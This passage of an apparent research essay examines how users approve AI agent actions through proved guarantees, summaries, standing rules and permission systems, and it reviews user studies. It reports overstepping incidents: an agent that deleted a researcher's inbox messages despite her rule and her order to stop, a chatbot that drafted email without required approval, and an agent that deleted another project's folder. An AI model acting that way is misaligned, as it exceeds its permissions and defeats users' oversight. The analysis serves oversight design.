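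The errors in translation were often systematic. Consider a rule that an agent's user might want:

(no email sent) U (user has approved)

U stands for "until", so most people would read this as "no email goes out until the user approves". If the user never approves and the program never sends anything, the program has followed that rule in everyday English, but the run violates the LTL formula because x U y also requires y to happen eventually. Half of the 2021 students, nine of the eleven 2022 students and two of the researchers missed this requirement in at least one translation. Some people also wrongly assumed that x has to stop once y begins, but the formula doesn't restrict what happens after approval.

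Operator names also caused mistakes. In the language used in the 2021 course, `after(x)` means that x is true in the next step. Some students wrote `after` between two events, as in English, and the software accepted this but gave it a meaning they didn't intend. The 2022 course renamed the operator `next_state`, which seems to have helped. The insurance readers made a similar mistake when they took "neglect" in its everyday sense.

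Earlier work by Vinter supports the same conclusion. According to Siu and colleagues, Vinter found that computer scientists trained in Z often reasoned about formal statements with the shortcuts people use for ordinary language, especially when the statements referred to real things. For instance, they tended to treat a case as relevant because it mentioned the same things as the rule, even if the rule didn't apply. Years of experience predicted accuracy better than the type of training. Approval requests are always about real things, such as colleagues and bills, so people may use the same shortcuts when reading them.

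### Experts with time to check

Human review of formal statements can still catch errors that proofs miss. *AuXSpec* (2026), a paper on turning programming problems into formal specifications, describes a human review of 300 problems that confirmed errors in 21 of them. One further error came to light during a proof. For nine of the faulty specifications, a proof had already correctly shown that a checking program agreed with the specification, but the specification itself was wrong. Only a person comparing the formal statement with the original problem noticed the error.

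Careful reviewers also miss mistakes. *A dataset of formalised theorem statements from the Annals of Mathematics* (2026) contains 50 statements that its creators formalised and reviewed by hand. Later audits by language models exposed mistakes in 11 of the formalisations. In seven other cases the formal statement was faithful, but the published theorem lacked an assumption that it needed. These theorems are far harder to state than a list of recipients, but the reviewers were better placed to find errors than a user whose agent is waiting for an answer, because they were looking for errors in a small number of documents that mattered to them.

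### Explaining a privacy guarantee to the public

Millions of people already live under one mathematical guarantee that almost none of them could state. Differential privacy is a way of publishing statistics while limiting what they reveal about any individual, and the US Census Bureau, Apple and Google have all used it. An analysis A is differentially private if, for any two databases D and D′ that differ in one person's entry, and any set S of possible results,

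Pr[A(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[A(D′) ∈ S]

Under differential privacy, adding or changing one person's data can make any result at most e^ε times as likely, where the number ε (epsilon) sets the limit. This factor is about 1.65 at ε = 0.5. At ε = 4 it is about 55, a limit that gives hardly any protection.

Organisations that use this technique have to explain it to people who will never read the formula. Cummings, Kaptchuk and Redmiles (2021), in *I need a better description*, collected 76 explanations from companies, news outlets and academic papers and summarised them in six short descriptions. They then asked 1,208 people to imagine sharing their salary or medical records. Some people saw one of the descriptions and others saw none. All of them said whether they thought various leaks could happen.

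Every description raised people's expectations of privacy in some respect, but haphazardly. One only called differential privacy the "gold standard" and the strongest guarantee available, without mentioning hackers, yet it nearly doubled the odds that a reader would think a hacker couldn't get their data. Whether that is true depends on the system. In the "local" version, each person's device scrambles their data before sending it, so a hacker finds no exact data to steal. In the "central" version, an organisation stores the real data and adds noise only to what it publishes, so a hacker who breaks in can read the real data. On average, people were right about roughly half of the possible leaks for a central system and fewer than half for a local one.

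This was partly because none of the descriptions said which version was in use, so even an ideal reader couldn't have answered all the questions. But most of the real explanations left this out too, and readers assumed protections that sounded plausible instead of staying neutral. People could make the same kind of guesses when they see the word "proved" on an approval screen.

*Towards Effective Differential Privacy Communication for Users' Data Sharing Decision and Comprehension* (Xiong, Wang and colleagues, 2020) reports four experiments in which people understood descriptions of what the guarantee implied for them better than descriptions of its definition or process. Smart, Nanayakkara and colleagues (2024), in *Models Matter*, applied this idea to the two versions by designing labels like those on food packaging. Each label had a row for each possible leak, such as a hack, a court order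 or a curious employee, and a mark showing whether the system prevents it. In a survey of 698 people, these labels were a promising way to set accurate expectations, while explanations of how the method works were not enough. Adding a short account of the process to the label increased people's trust, which is good only if the label is accurate.

ε is harder to explain because it is a matter of degree. Nanayakkara, Smart and colleagues (2023), in *What Are the Chances?*, asked 963 people to imagine an employee who wants to give a manager a bad review and fears retaliation. The company will publish the number of bad reviews with some random noise added. Everyone else has given a good review, so the true number is either 0 or 1, and the manager guesses that the employee complained whenever the published number is above ½. With the standard type of noise, the chance that a real complaint leads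 the manager to this guess is

1 − ½e^(−ε/2)

which is 61% at ε = 0.5 and 93% at ε = 4. Few employees could get from ε to those percentages, so the researchers did the sum for them. The explanation for ε = 0.5 said that if the employee takes part, 61 out of 100 potential reports will lead the manager to believe they complained, compared with 39 if they don't.

People who saw the odds, with or without a picture, answered questions about the risk more accurately than people who saw sample reports containing noisy numbers. The samples seem to have confused readers, so raw examples don't automatically help. Compared with an earlier explanation that left out ε, the odds also made people more likely to feel that they had enough information to decide. People were less willing to share when the protection was weaker, so the information affected their choices as well as how accurately they answered.

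The questions were easy for anyone who could see the odds. One asked whether the manager was more than twice as likely to suspect a complaint if the employee complained, which only required comparing 61 with 39. So the experiment shows that people can use the consequences of a formal guarantee once someone has worked them out, but it provides little evidence about whether they could work them out alone. Experts may be inclined to present the parameter itself. Those interviewed for *We Need a Standard* (2025), which proposes a standard privacy label, agreed that ε was one of the key items, and one called it a "Rosetta Stone" for comparing systems. It probably does help people compare systems if they understand what it means.

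### Recipient lists and spending caps

The guarantee about Bob is much simpler than any of these. It involves no probabilities, and it also avoids the difficulties with time, because ClauZ3 keeps its records of emails and payments as an unordered set. Its vocabulary consists of things like lists of permitted recipients, counts and sums, so an agent cannot currently promise that one event will come before another. (The developers list checks on the order of tool calls as a possible addition, which would bring the trouble with "until" along with it.)

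A recipient list also makes it quicker to search for a bad case. To see who might receive an email, a reader only has to check each address on the list, however many branches the program has. Users also know their own intentions, whereas players of the capture-the-flag game had to learn unfamiliar rules. If people attend to a short list of familiar addresses, they will probably understand it far more than 45% of the time.

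The guarantee mentions only an email's recipients, so that prediction doesn't cover its contents. The capture-the-flag players at least knew what counted as losing, whereas an email user may not realise that sending confidential notes to Bob would be a loss until it happens.

A spending cap is slightly harder to understand because it applies to only one program. In one of ClauZ3's examples, a user asks an agent to pay a card bill of up to $500, and the prover shows that, on both branches, the program pays only the card and never more than $500. A user who approves ten such programs has allowed up to $5,000 of spending, even though each screen showed $500 and each proof was sound.

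Several simple guarantees can also be harder to understand together than separately. A sample approval request for ClauZ3 has three lines: `emails.only(['jie@example.com'])`, `emails.at_most(1)` and `emails.unique_recipients()`. If `at_most(1)` limits the total number of emails to one, the third line adds nothing, since one email can't reach the same person twice. A reader who doesn't notice this may wonder what extra protection the third line gives, or feel safer with three guarantees than with two. All three lines are limits, so a program that sends nothing satisfies them. Specialists distinguish safety, which means that nothing bad happens, from liveness, which means that something good eventually does. Most people who approve this request will assume that Jie will get an email, but none of the three lines guarantees that.

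As of December 2026, no published experiment seems to test whether people understand summaries of proved agent contracts. The closest is *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026), in which 80 volunteers used one of four interfaces to approve or deny actions proposed by an agent. It measured both their comprehension and their decisions, but involved no proofs. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) asked people to rate, from 1 to 7, how clearly they understood what each of their permission decisions allowed. Such ratings may not reflect actual understanding, since TermSight's readers felt that they understood more but scored no higher.

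## How can a summary of a proved guarantee mislead?

Suppose an approval screen replaced the line `emails.only(['bob@example.com'])` with the sentence "Proved: every email recipient is Bob". The prover has established the guarantee behind it, but a user could read the sentence carefully and still believe several things that nobody has proved.

### What "only Bob" leaves open

Each program in this table satisfies the guarantee, but few users who asked for a status report would be happy with any of them. The right-hand column lists guarantees from ClauZ3's examples that would rule out each program.

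| What the program does | Guarantee that would rule it out |
|---|---|
| Sends no email | None of the email guarantees |
| Sends Bob a thousand messages | `emails.unique_recipients()` |
| Copies a private file into the message | None, though a limit on length would help |
| Emails Bob and also spends the user's money | `bank.max_spend`, with the limit set to zero |

The guarantee allows the thousand messages and the private file because it restricts only the address, while the user wanted one email containing one report. Adding `unique_recipients()` would prevent the thousand messages, because it forbids emailing the same address twice. The private file is harder to block. ClauZ3 doesn't track where the text of a message came from, so an agent can't promise that none of it came from a particular file. A limit on length would stop the agent from emailing a customer database, but a password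 would be short enough to send.

A program that sends no email satisfies the guarantee "every email goes to Bob", just as someone without a car can truthfully say that all their cars are electric. Even experts overlook this. *Intent Formalization* (Lahiri, 2026) describes a specification that GPT-4 wrote for a program that finds the elements two lists have in common. It required the result to contain only elements found in both lists, with no duplicates. Expert reviewers labelled the specification "strong", but a program that always returns an empty list would satisfy it. An agent that sends no email does little harm, but one that satisfies "never pays more than $500" by paying nothing could leave the user with a late fee.

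The guarantee covers only email, so it doesn't stop the payment in the table's last row. Because the sentence doesn't mention money, readers may assume the program won't spend any, much as readers of the differential privacy descriptions assumed protections that nobody had mentioned. They will usually be right if the program uses no banking functions, but they can't tell from the sentence whether it does. ClauZ3's draft design for the approval screen instead treats anything without a relevant guarantee as "unknown, not safe".

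The sentence also leaves out assumptions about the trusted layer and the world outside it. It mentions emails and Bob, but the proof is about calls to a function named `send_email` and a string of characters. If the user knows two people called Bob and the agent picked the wrong one's address, the sentence is false even though the proof holds. The sentence is also false if the real `send_email` does more than its description in the trusted layer. ClauZ3's developers acknowledge that their tool moves trust to a small audited layer and "does not abolish trust".

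Finally, the word "proved" can lend credibility to claims that nobody checked. A summary might say "Proved: this program safely sends Bob the release report" when the prover checked who could receive an email, but not whether one would be sent, whether it would contain the report, or whether sending it was safe. A reader can't tell from the summary how little of it was proved. The draft ClauZ3 screen therefore separates the agent's own explanation from the verified facts. Anyone who wanted to deceive an approver could exploit all of these gaps.

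### Two translations

The agent translates the user's wish into a formal guarantee, and then a person or program summarizes the guarantee in ordinary language. Either step can change the meaning, so both have to be faithful.

For the step from wish to guarantee, Dai, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Validating Autoformalized Specifications via Contrapuntal Languages*, give precise definitions. A formal statement is sound if it admits only behaviour that the user intends, and complete if it admits all of it. In symbols, where Intended is the set of everything the user has in mind:

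sound: Allowed(G) ⊆ Intended

complete: Intended ⊆ Allowed(G)

Suppose that an agent could do only six things:

- A: send Bob the report
- B: send Bob the report with a friendly greeting
- C: send nothing
- D: send Bob forty copies of the report
- E: send Bob the report and a list of salaries
- F: send Ann the report

The user would be happy with A or B, so Intended = {A, B}.

| Guarantee | Allows | Sound? | Complete? |
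|---|---|---|---|
| Every email goes to Bob | A, B, C, D, E | No | Yes |
| Every email goes to Bob, and there is at most one | A, B, C, E | No | Yes |
| No email at all | C | No | No |
| Exactly one email, to Bob, with exactly this text | A | Yes | No |
| Exactly one email, to Bob, with the report and at most a greeting | A, B | Yes | Yes |

(Lahiri uses "sound" and "complete" the other way round, so it is worth checking which convention a paper follows.)

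Soundness protects a user who approves a single plan. The guarantee that fixes the exact text excludes a harmless greeting, but that makes no difference if the agent's plan doesn't include one. Completeness matters more when one guarantee has to cover many later plans, because an incomplete guarantee would block some good plans. In practice, a user may settle for less than strict soundness, since sending nothing is often acceptable even though nobody asked for it.

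At the step from guarantee to summary, the danger runs the other way. Let Allowed(S) be everything that a careful reader of the summary S would think the program might do. A user who reads only the summary is safe if

Runs(P) ⊆ Allowed(G) ⊆ Allowed(S) ⊆ Acceptable

The prover shows that the program satisfies the guarantee, and the user judges whether the summary is acceptable. The summary must never seem stricter than the guarantee. Suppose the guarantee lets the program email only Bob, any number of times. "Emails can go only to Bob" is an accurate summary. "Bob will get one email" is misleading because the guarantee also allows forty. "This program can send email" doesn't seem stricter than the guarantee, but it is so vague that a sensible user would refuse it.

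Errors in the two translations can also hide each other. Suppose the user wants the agent to send one email to Bob, the agent guarantees only that every email it sends goes to Bob, and the summary reads "Sends one email to Bob". The summary matches the user's wish, so comparing the two won't reveal that the guarantee is too weak. A summary writer who knows what the user asked for could easily make this mistake.

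### From the wish to the guarantee

Lahiri argues that only the user can ultimately say whether a specification is right. A request to remove duplicates from the list 1, 2, 3, 2, 4 could mean keeping one 2 or removing both. Each reading can be formally specified, and a prover would accept a correct program for either.

Language models often write specifications that are too weak, even when the request is clear. Dai and colleagues cite a study in which GPT-5 wrote specifications for short Python tasks. Of the specifications that raised no false alarms on the correct program, only 39.5% rejected every faulty version of it. One task in *Verus-SpecGym* (2026) required pairs of numbers with no common factor greater than 1. One model's specification required only that the numbers not both be even, so it accepted 3 and 6. Another model wrote a specification so complicated that it rejected correct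 answers.

*Are LLM-Generated Formal Specifications Faithful to Their Requirements?* (2026) reports a harder test, in which models saw a requirement and a program that failed to meet it, so a faithful specification should make verification fail. Human reviewers judged only 14 of 50 specifications by GPT-5.4 mini, a small model, to be correct. They classed 11 as weak and another 14 as "misled", presumably because the model had described the faulty program instead of the requirement. More capable models wrote more specifications that the checking software accepted, but faithfulness didn't improve in proportion.

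Reference answers have similar faults. *Isomorphism Is Not Enough* (2026), an audit of a benchmark for verified programs, identified 21 problems whose official specification was based on a misreading of the task. Ten others had constraints that were too strict or too loose, and four lacked a clause for an unusual case.

These results probably overstate the risk for `emails.only`, because listing addresses is much easier than specifying an algorithm. But an agent can leave out a limit on the number of emails as easily as a model can leave out a condition on numbers. The user's wish may also be unclear. Someone who types "send the team the report" may not have thought about whether the team includes two contractors.

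### Templates and language models

Software can write the summary from a fixed template. The engineer who defines `only` would also write one sentence for it with a blank, such as "every email recipient is in ___", and the approval service would fill in the addresses from the data the prover used. ClauZ3's draft design proposes summaries like this. An engineer has to check each template only once. A mistake in a template would mislead every user who saw it, but one correction would fix it for all of them.

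Templates are literal, so readers have to work out the implications themselves. "Every email recipient is in ["bob@example.com"]" is exact, but it doesn't mention that the program might send no messages or a thousand. Three guarantees produce three sentences, with no explanation of their combined effect. Templates also depend on a small, fixed vocabulary. ClauZ3 has one, but an engineer couldn't write a sentence in advance for every formula in a general-purpose logic.

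A language model can write a more readable and informative summary than the template's, such as "This program can email Bob and nobody else, but it may send any number of messages with any content". It could also write "This program sends Bob your release report", which is easy to read but implies that an email will be sent and will contain the report, neither of which is guaranteed. Summaries become inaccurate in this way when the writer fills gaps in the formal text with likely details, and the user's request is the most obvious source of them.

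### Describing the guarantee without seeing the request

*claimcheck* (Amster, Baker and colleagues, 2026) presents a tool of the same name to prevent that kind of drift. One model describes in English what the formal text guarantees, without seeing the request. A second model then checks whether the description and the request express the same guarantee. In one example, the request was to remove the front element from an array. The first model described the formal text as keeping every element except the last, and the second pointed out that this removed an element from the wrong end.

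Amster and colleagues tested the tool on 3,234 pairs of requirements and formal texts. Of these, 362 had specifications in Dafny, a programming language with a built-in verifier. The rest were competition mathematics problems stated in Lean, Isabelle or Rocq, which are languages for formal proofs. In about a third of the pairs, the researchers had rewritten the formal text without changing its meaning, which kept a model from scoring well just by noticing that someone had edited the text.

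The table gives each method's average of two percentages: the share of faithful texts it accepted and the share of faulty texts it caught. The first method is a single call to a model that sees both the requirement and the formal text. The second makes the same call but adds a list of harmless rewrites and common errors, which claimcheck's second model also receives.

| Method | Lean | Isabelle | Rocq | Dafny |
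|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single call | 79.7 | 81.5 | 79.6 | 84.0 |
| Single call with list | 83.2 | 85.3 | 83.0 | 88.9 |
| claimcheck | 87.9 | 91.3 | 88.0 | 93.1 |

The tool scored 8.2 to 9.8 points higher than the plain single call, and 4.2 to 6.0 points higher than the call with the list. When Amster and colleagues let the first model see the request, the share of faulty texts the tool caught fell by 6.0 to 8.8 percentage points. This is good evidence that a model's description of a formal text shifts towards what the user asked for once it has seen the request. It is also a reason not to show the request to any model that writes summaries for an approval screen.

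All 182 faulty Dafny examples passed verification, but they were chosen because they pass, so the figure doesn't show how often faulty specifications get past a verifier in practice. The examples do show that a verifier can't help with this problem, because the requirement isn't part of its input.

Most of the tool's gain came from raising fewer false alarms. This is useful because people learn to ignore warnings that are often false, but a missed fault is usually worse for someone relying on a guarantee. In Dafny, the tool missed about 10 of the 182 faulty examples and wrongly rejected about 15 of the 180 faithful ones. In Lean, it missed roughly 77 of the 665 faulty statements (catching 88.4%), while the single call with the list missed 27 (catching 95.9%).

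The advantage may also shrink as models improve. When Gemini 3.7 Flash was the second model, it scored above 91 in every language with a single plain call, and a version of claimcheck that also showed it the formal text did about as well as the single call with the list. Amster and colleagues mention an earlier comparison on model-written Lean statements, where translating back into English did worse than showing a model both texts. Many of the faults in their own test were also easy to spot. In Isabelle, 92% of the faulty statements were the original with a "not" in front.

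The tool checks whether two texts express the same guarantee. This check would need to change slightly for agent contracts, because almost all of them are weaker than the requests behind them. "Every email goes to Bob" doesn't mean the same as "send Bob the release report", so a strict judge would report a mismatch every time, and users would soon ignore it. It would be more useful for the second model to list the differences and let the user decide which ones matter. The first model's blind description could also serve as the summary.

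### Writing the guarantee in two contrasting languages

Another way to check a specification is to ask a model for it many times and take the most common answer. Dai and colleagues show how this fails on one task, which was to find the last position in a list where a number is smaller than the one before it, or return −1 if there is none. Of 30 specifications that a model wrote, eight made the same mistake of also allowing −1 when such a position existed. Only five were right, so the mistaken version won the vote. By their definitions it was complete but unsound, and it accepted a faulty program that returned −1 for the list 6, 0, 1, 2, 3, when the right answer was 1.

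Dai and colleagues' own method makes it harder for a model to repeat a mistake. The model first writes ten attempts at the specification. A program then cuts these into fragments and builds two small formal languages from them. Both languages can express every attempt, but each attempt has a different structure in each language. The model writes ten new specifications in each language, and the method accepts a specification only if a solver proves it equivalent to one in the other language. The model can't copy the structure of a mistake from one language into the other, so Dai and colleagues expected matching answers to be right more often.

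They tested this on two sets of programming tasks, HumanEval+ and the harder LiveCodeBench. The share of accepted specifications that were correct was 12.0% higher than with the best of three rival methods on HumanEval+, and 42.9% higher on LiveCodeBench. Accepted specifications that allowed all the correct behaviour in the tests also rejected more faulty programs, 98.6% against 92.8% on HumanEval+ and 96.2% against 78.3% on LiveCodeBench.

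Those improvements came with a low acceptance rate. The method accepted a specification for only 29.8% of HumanEval+ tasks and 8.8% of LiveCodeBench tasks, while voting accepted one for 73.3% and 48.8%. Voting must often have been wrong, because the models' first attempts included a correct specification for only 39.2% and 13.0% of tasks. Getting no answer is safer for a user than getting a wrong one, but someone still has to check the guarantee when the method doesn't answer.

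The method also accepted some wrong specifications. Between 44% and 81% of those it accepted were correct, depending on the model, the tasks and how strictly Dai and colleagues counted. The method derives both languages from the same first attempts, so a misunderstanding shared by all of those attempts can remain in both. Using contrasting languages reduced the chance that two wrong specifications were wrong in the same way from 25% to 22% on HumanEval+, and from 10% to 6% on LiveCodeBench.

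Disagreement between the languages may be more useful for approvals than agreement. One task asked whether a word, or any rotation of its letters, appears inside another word, but didn't cover the case where the word to look for is empty. In one language, eight of ten specifications made the answer "no" for that case, while in the other all ten made it "yes". Neither answer is a mistake, so the right response is to ask the user. TiCoder, which Lahiri helped develop, asks such questions by showing a programmer test cases on which candidate programs give different results. In a study of 15 professional developers, it raised the share of correct judgements about AI-written code from 40% to 84%. For the email to the team, an agent could similarly ask, "Should the two contractors get this?"

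### When the summary and the guarantee disagree

Suppose the summary reads "Emails go only to Bob", but the proved guarantee is `only(["bob@example.com", "ann@example.com"])`. The user approves, and the program emails Ann. The approval service would have a valid receipt for the user's approval. On O'Neill's account, though, people consent to things under a description, and the only description the user read excluded Ann.

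Most people don't seem to see it that way when the longer text is a legal contract. Furth-Matzkin and Sommers (2019), in *Consumer Psychology and the Problem of Fine Print Fraud*, described a car buyer called William to 57 members of the public and 57 students and alumni of Harvard and Yale law schools. A salesperson tells William that a payment plan has no fees and shows him a flyer for "No Fee Financing". William signs without reading the terms, which impose a $2.99 fee on every payment. Of the members of the public, 62% agreed that William had consented to the fee and 84% expected a court to make him pay it. The figures for the legally trained group were 38% and 51%. Both groups tended to think it would be unfair to make him pay.

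In another of their experiments, people wrote down what they would do in the buyer's place after the salesperson had lied. When the signed terms mentioned the fee, 73% would just pay and 10% mentioned legal action, compared with 15% and 57% when the terms didn't mention it. In a further experiment, when the fee was in the contract, people thought the buyer was about equally bound whether or not the salesperson had lied.

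The purchases were imaginary, and people may behave differently with their own money. Still, users of an approval screen may react similarly when they find that the guarantee allowed something the summary had ruled out. If they blame themselves for not opening the formal text, they won't report the problem, and developers may never learn that their summaries are wrong.

American law often protects deceived buyers more than the public expects. Furth-Matzkin and Sommers cite cases in which courts let people who had been lied to challenge the written terms, and every state has a statute against deceptive business practices. But courts aren't consistent. In a 2005 case, a loan officer told borrowers that their mortgage's early repayment penalty lasted two years, when the contract set it at five. The court held them to the contract because they could have read it.

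American pension law requires employers to give members a plain summary of their plan. In a 2011 case about the insurer CIGNA, the Supreme Court decided that the summary isn't part of the plan, so members couldn't use the provision for enforcing a plan's terms to get relief for misrepresentations in the summary. But it also decided that, under a different provision, courts may order changes to the plan itself to remedy false disclosures.

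Creative Commons, an organisation that publishes standard copyright licences, puts a short summary called a deed in front of each licence. Waller, Passera and Haapio (2022), in *Layered Contracts*, quote its notice that the deed is "not a substitute for" the licence and "has no legal value". The licence therefore prevails if the two conflict, but the organisation also tries to prevent conflicts. It explains in a design note, *Deed*, that an earlier deed told people to credit an author "in the manner specified". It removed the phrase because it seemed to mean that authors could demand more than the licence requires. It also decided against linking every part of the deed to the matching part of the licence, because readers might think that clicking every link was as good as reading the licence.

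A similar notice on an approval screen would make the formal guarantee the official text, but users would then be told to rely on the text that the summary was meant to spare them from reading. Creative Commons can revise one deed with great care because millions of people use the same few licences, but on an approval screen only the templates could get that much care.

It would be fairer to treat users as having consented only to what both the summary and the formal guarantee allow. Software can't enforce that rule directly, because the prover can't process English sentences. But the rule puts the blame for a conflict on whoever supplied the summary, which gives them a reason to use a clumsy template rather than a fluent paragraph that nobody has checked.

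## Should people approve each action, a standing rule, or leave the check to someone else?

Even with a perfect summary, the user still has to answer one request after another. A standing rule, a permission set in advance that decides many later actions, can reduce that work. So can leaving some or all of the checking to someone else or to software.

### Asking, writing down and enforcing

Michael and Roesner (2026), in *How Agents Ask for Permission*, reviewed 21 proposed permission systems and tried out five commercial agents. They sorted the systems by how users state what they permit, how software turns this into an internal rule, and how it enforces the rule. A user might tick "always", "once" or "never", write a sentence, or write a program. The software might apply the user's rule exactly as written, or use a language model to translate it or to infer a rule from the task. Enforcement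 can come from ordinary code, a model's judgement, or the user's answer to a prompt. Some systems have no enforcement and rely on the agent to comply.

A clear rule can still have no effect. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan recounts how a safety researcher told an open-source agent to confirm before acting. The agent began deleting messages from her real inbox anyway and didn't stop when she told it to. No software enforced her rule. ClauZ3 does better here because its prover checks the same guarantee that the user approves.

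Michael and Roesner looked for little effort for the user, rules with a formal basis, and enforcement that doesn't depend on an AI's judgement. Every proposal had at least one of these qualities, but none fully achieved all three. Most of the commercial agents either prompted the user constantly or used an automated reviewer that the user could barely see or control. Michael and Roesner set email drafting in the Claude chatbot to "Needs approval", but Claude created a draft without asking, and the browser's log recorded that no approval was required. They reproduced this at least three times in June and July 2026 and reported it to Anthropic.

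### Eighteen actions in a simulated day

Yan's August 2026 study compared three designs in a test with 113 Americans who didn't work in software. Each participant supervised an agent through the same scripted day of 18 actions. Eleven were necessary for the participant's assigned tasks, such as replying to a dinner host and booking a ride to the airport. The other seven were overreach, such as reading the participant's bank transactions to help with a trip budget.

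One group of 34 people approved or denied every action. For a second group of 44, a language model reviewed the actions first. It let eight through and passed ten, including all seven cases of overreach, to the participant. The remaining 35 people set four standing rules before the day began, choosing "do it automatically", "ask me first" or "never" for each category: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things, and reading private information. Five of the 18 actions, such as looking up the travel time to the airport, fell outside these categories and ran automatically.

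| Design | Overreach blocked | Approval requests per person | Decision time, including setting rules | Overreach approved when asked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approve every action | 59.6% | 18.0 | 142 seconds | 40.3% |
| Automated review | 53.9% | 10.0 | 120 seconds | 46.1% |
| Standing rules | 39.6% | 10.9 | 129 seconds | 66.8% |

People with standing rules blocked the least overreach. In Yan's statistical model, they blocked 20.1 percentage points less than people who approved every action (95% confidence interval 8.1 to 32.1). They also blocked 14.5 points less than automated review did, but that difference was no longer statistically reliable after correction for multiple comparisons. Under all three designs, most of the necessary actions went ahead and people felt about equally in control.

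The rules did little because most of them sent the decision back to the participant. Participants chose "ask" for 114 of the 140 rules, "never" for 16 and "automatically" for 10. The 35 participants each faced seven cases of overreach, or 245 in total. The "ask" rules returned 199 of these to the participants, who approved 133 and denied 66. The "never" rules blocked 31 and the "automatically" rules let 15 through. Participants had therefore approved by hand 133 of the 148 cases that went ahead.

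"Ask" was a reasonable choice for most categories. Spending money covered the airport ride that the participant needed and a $25 lounge pass that they hadn't requested, so "never" would have blocked both. Across the group, "never" rules blocked 11 necessary actions. Reading private information was different, because every such action that day was overreach and a ban would have blocked nothing necessary. But 23 of the 35 chose "ask" for it and only 10 chose "never". They couldn't know in advance which actions would be necessary, and probably wanted to decide case by case.

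The high approval rate in this group when people were asked is harder to explain. Part of the reason may be that people who felt strongly had already chosen "never", so the software mostly asked people who were more relaxed. That can't be the whole explanation, because even counting everything the rules blocked, 60% of the overreach went ahead in this group, compared with 40% among people who decided on each action separately. Setting the rules may have made people feel that they had already dealt with the risk, but the study can't show whether this happened.

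The comparison was only partly randomised. Yan first assigned people to the three designs at random, then recruited more people for the standing rules alone because that group was too small. These later recruits made up more than half of the group. In the original random sample, the 16 people using standing rules blocked 25 points less overreach than people approving every action, so the later recruits don't explain the result. With so few people, though, the true difference could be anywhere from about 10 to 40 points.

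### Approving overreach on purpose

Yan judged each action by whether the assigned task required it and whether the participant wanted the agent to do it. These standards can conflict. "Overreach" means only that the task didn't require the action, so someone who approves it may simply be agreeing to something extra. This table shows how often people approved each case when asked.

| Action beyond the task | Approve every action | Automated review | Standing rules |
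|---|---|---|---|
| Call the airport to confirm the flight | 88% | 84% | 100% |
| Add $12 travel insurance | 35% | 50% | 61% |
| Buy a $25 airport lounge pass | 32% | 39% | 61% |
| Permanently delete an old timesheet | 35% | 36% | 59% |
| Read recent bank transactions | 35% | 41% | 65% |
| Read private messages | 35% | 43% | 74% |
| Post publicly that the user is travelling | 21% | 30% | 48% |

Nobody had asked the agent to call the airport, but many travellers would be glad if it did. If someone reads that request and decides they want the call, they have authorised it autonomously, in Faden and Beauchamp's sense, and nothing has gone wrong. Excluding the call, the overall approval rates would be 32%, 40% and 61%, so the difference between the designs doesn't depend on it.

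Some of the other approvals look less deliberate. Before the simulated day, participants had answered sample questions about what an agent should do automatically, after asking, or never. In the rules group, 56 requests concerned overreach that the same person had earlier said should never happen, and participants approved 24 of them. They may have changed their minds when they saw a particular case, or they may have clicked yes to keep the day moving. The accounts were also imaginary, so nobody risked exposing private messages or losing $12.

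### Approvals with limits

Yan suggests that software could learn narrower rules from repeated decisions. If a user keeps approving messages to one person, for example, the software could offer a rule for that person alone. Li, Khabra and colleagues (*Options, Not Clicks*, 2026) built a similar system called ConLeash. It sits between an agent and its tools, offers the user narrower or broader approvals, and reuses each approval only within its limits.

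In one ConLeash example, an agent asks to email a sales brochure to a customer. Many agents would offer only "allow once" or "always allow", and "always allow" would cover every later email, with any attachment and to any recipient. ConLeash also offers choices in between that limit both the files and the recipients. When the agent wants to search for prices, the user can allow searches of one file or of the whole sales folder. If the user picks the folder, later searches inside it need no approval, but searching the entire home directory requires a new request.

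ConLeash describes each tool call by where the data comes from, where it goes, whether it is sensitive, and what the call does to it, such as reading or deleting. Write φ for the new call and φ′ for an earlier approval, and read ⊑ as "no broader than". The new call is covered if

φ ⊑ φ′, which means source ⊑ source′, destination ⊑ destination′, sensitivity ⊑ sensitivity′ and effects ⊑ effects′

All four conditions must hold. A file is no broader than its folder, so permission to read the sales folder covers reading a price list inside it. It doesn't cover deleting the list, which has a different effect, or emailing it, which sends it to a different destination. Users can also write bans in ordinary language, and these bans override every approval. ConLeash tracks sensitive data from one step to the next, so an agent can't evade a ban by compressing a secret file before sending it.

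Sixteen people tried ConLeash for about an hour each. They completed three tasks with it and three with ordinary permission buttons. They chose a limited version of "always allow" for 46.3% of their decisions with ConLeash, and an unlimited version for 13.3% with the ordinary buttons. Their earlier approvals covered 41.9% of the agent's tool calls, which then ran without a prompt. Fifteen people preferred ConLeash and one had no preference. In three further tasks they wrote 48 bans in their own words, and the system enforced 45. The other three bans, such as "don't touch my photos", were too vague.

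These results show that people will use limited approvals and like them, but not that people are safer, because Li and colleagues don't report how often participants refused when the agent went beyond an earlier approval. After Yan's study, that would be the most useful figure to have, since a well-placed limit only leads to another approval request, which the user may also approve.

In 50 recorded sessions from developers' ordinary work, ConLeash caught 278 of the 291 cases in which it should have asked the user because a tool call exceeded what they had already allowed. Claude Code's automated reviewer caught six. The comparison favors ConLeash because Li and colleagues used ConLeash's own definition to decide what counted, and many of the calls may have been harmless. They accept that the reviewer has a different purpose, which is to spot actions that are dangerous in themselves. Still,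 one of its misses was worrying, because it let an agent working on one project delete a folder belonging to another, treating the deletion as an ordinary operation on local files.

Both ConLeash and the standing rules in Yan's study need a way to decide which actions a rule covers. ConLeash uses a language model to describe each call, and ordinary code then compares the description with earlier approvals but can't correct it if it's wrong. Yan separately tested a model that sorted tools into categories from their names, descriptions and expected inputs. In a simulation, "never" rules based on its labels failed to stop 14% of the tools they should have covered.

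A formal guarantee could avoid this guesswork. Suppose a user has a standing rule R that approves any plan whose emails go only to Bob and Ann. A later plan with the guarantee G, `emails.only(["bob@example.com"])`, satisfies the rule because Allowed(G) ⊆ Allowed(R), and software can confirm this by comparing the two lists of recipients. Spending caps are harder to handle because each one applies to a single plan, so a standing approval would need a running total across plans.

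### When circumstances change

People set standing rules based on what they know at the time. Bob may later join a competitor, or someone may save a list of salaries in the sales folder. The rule's wording would be the same and every check would still pass, but the user might no longer agree to what the rule allows. In Manson and O'Neill's terms, a standing rule can keep a waiver in force long after it has stopped serving its purpose.

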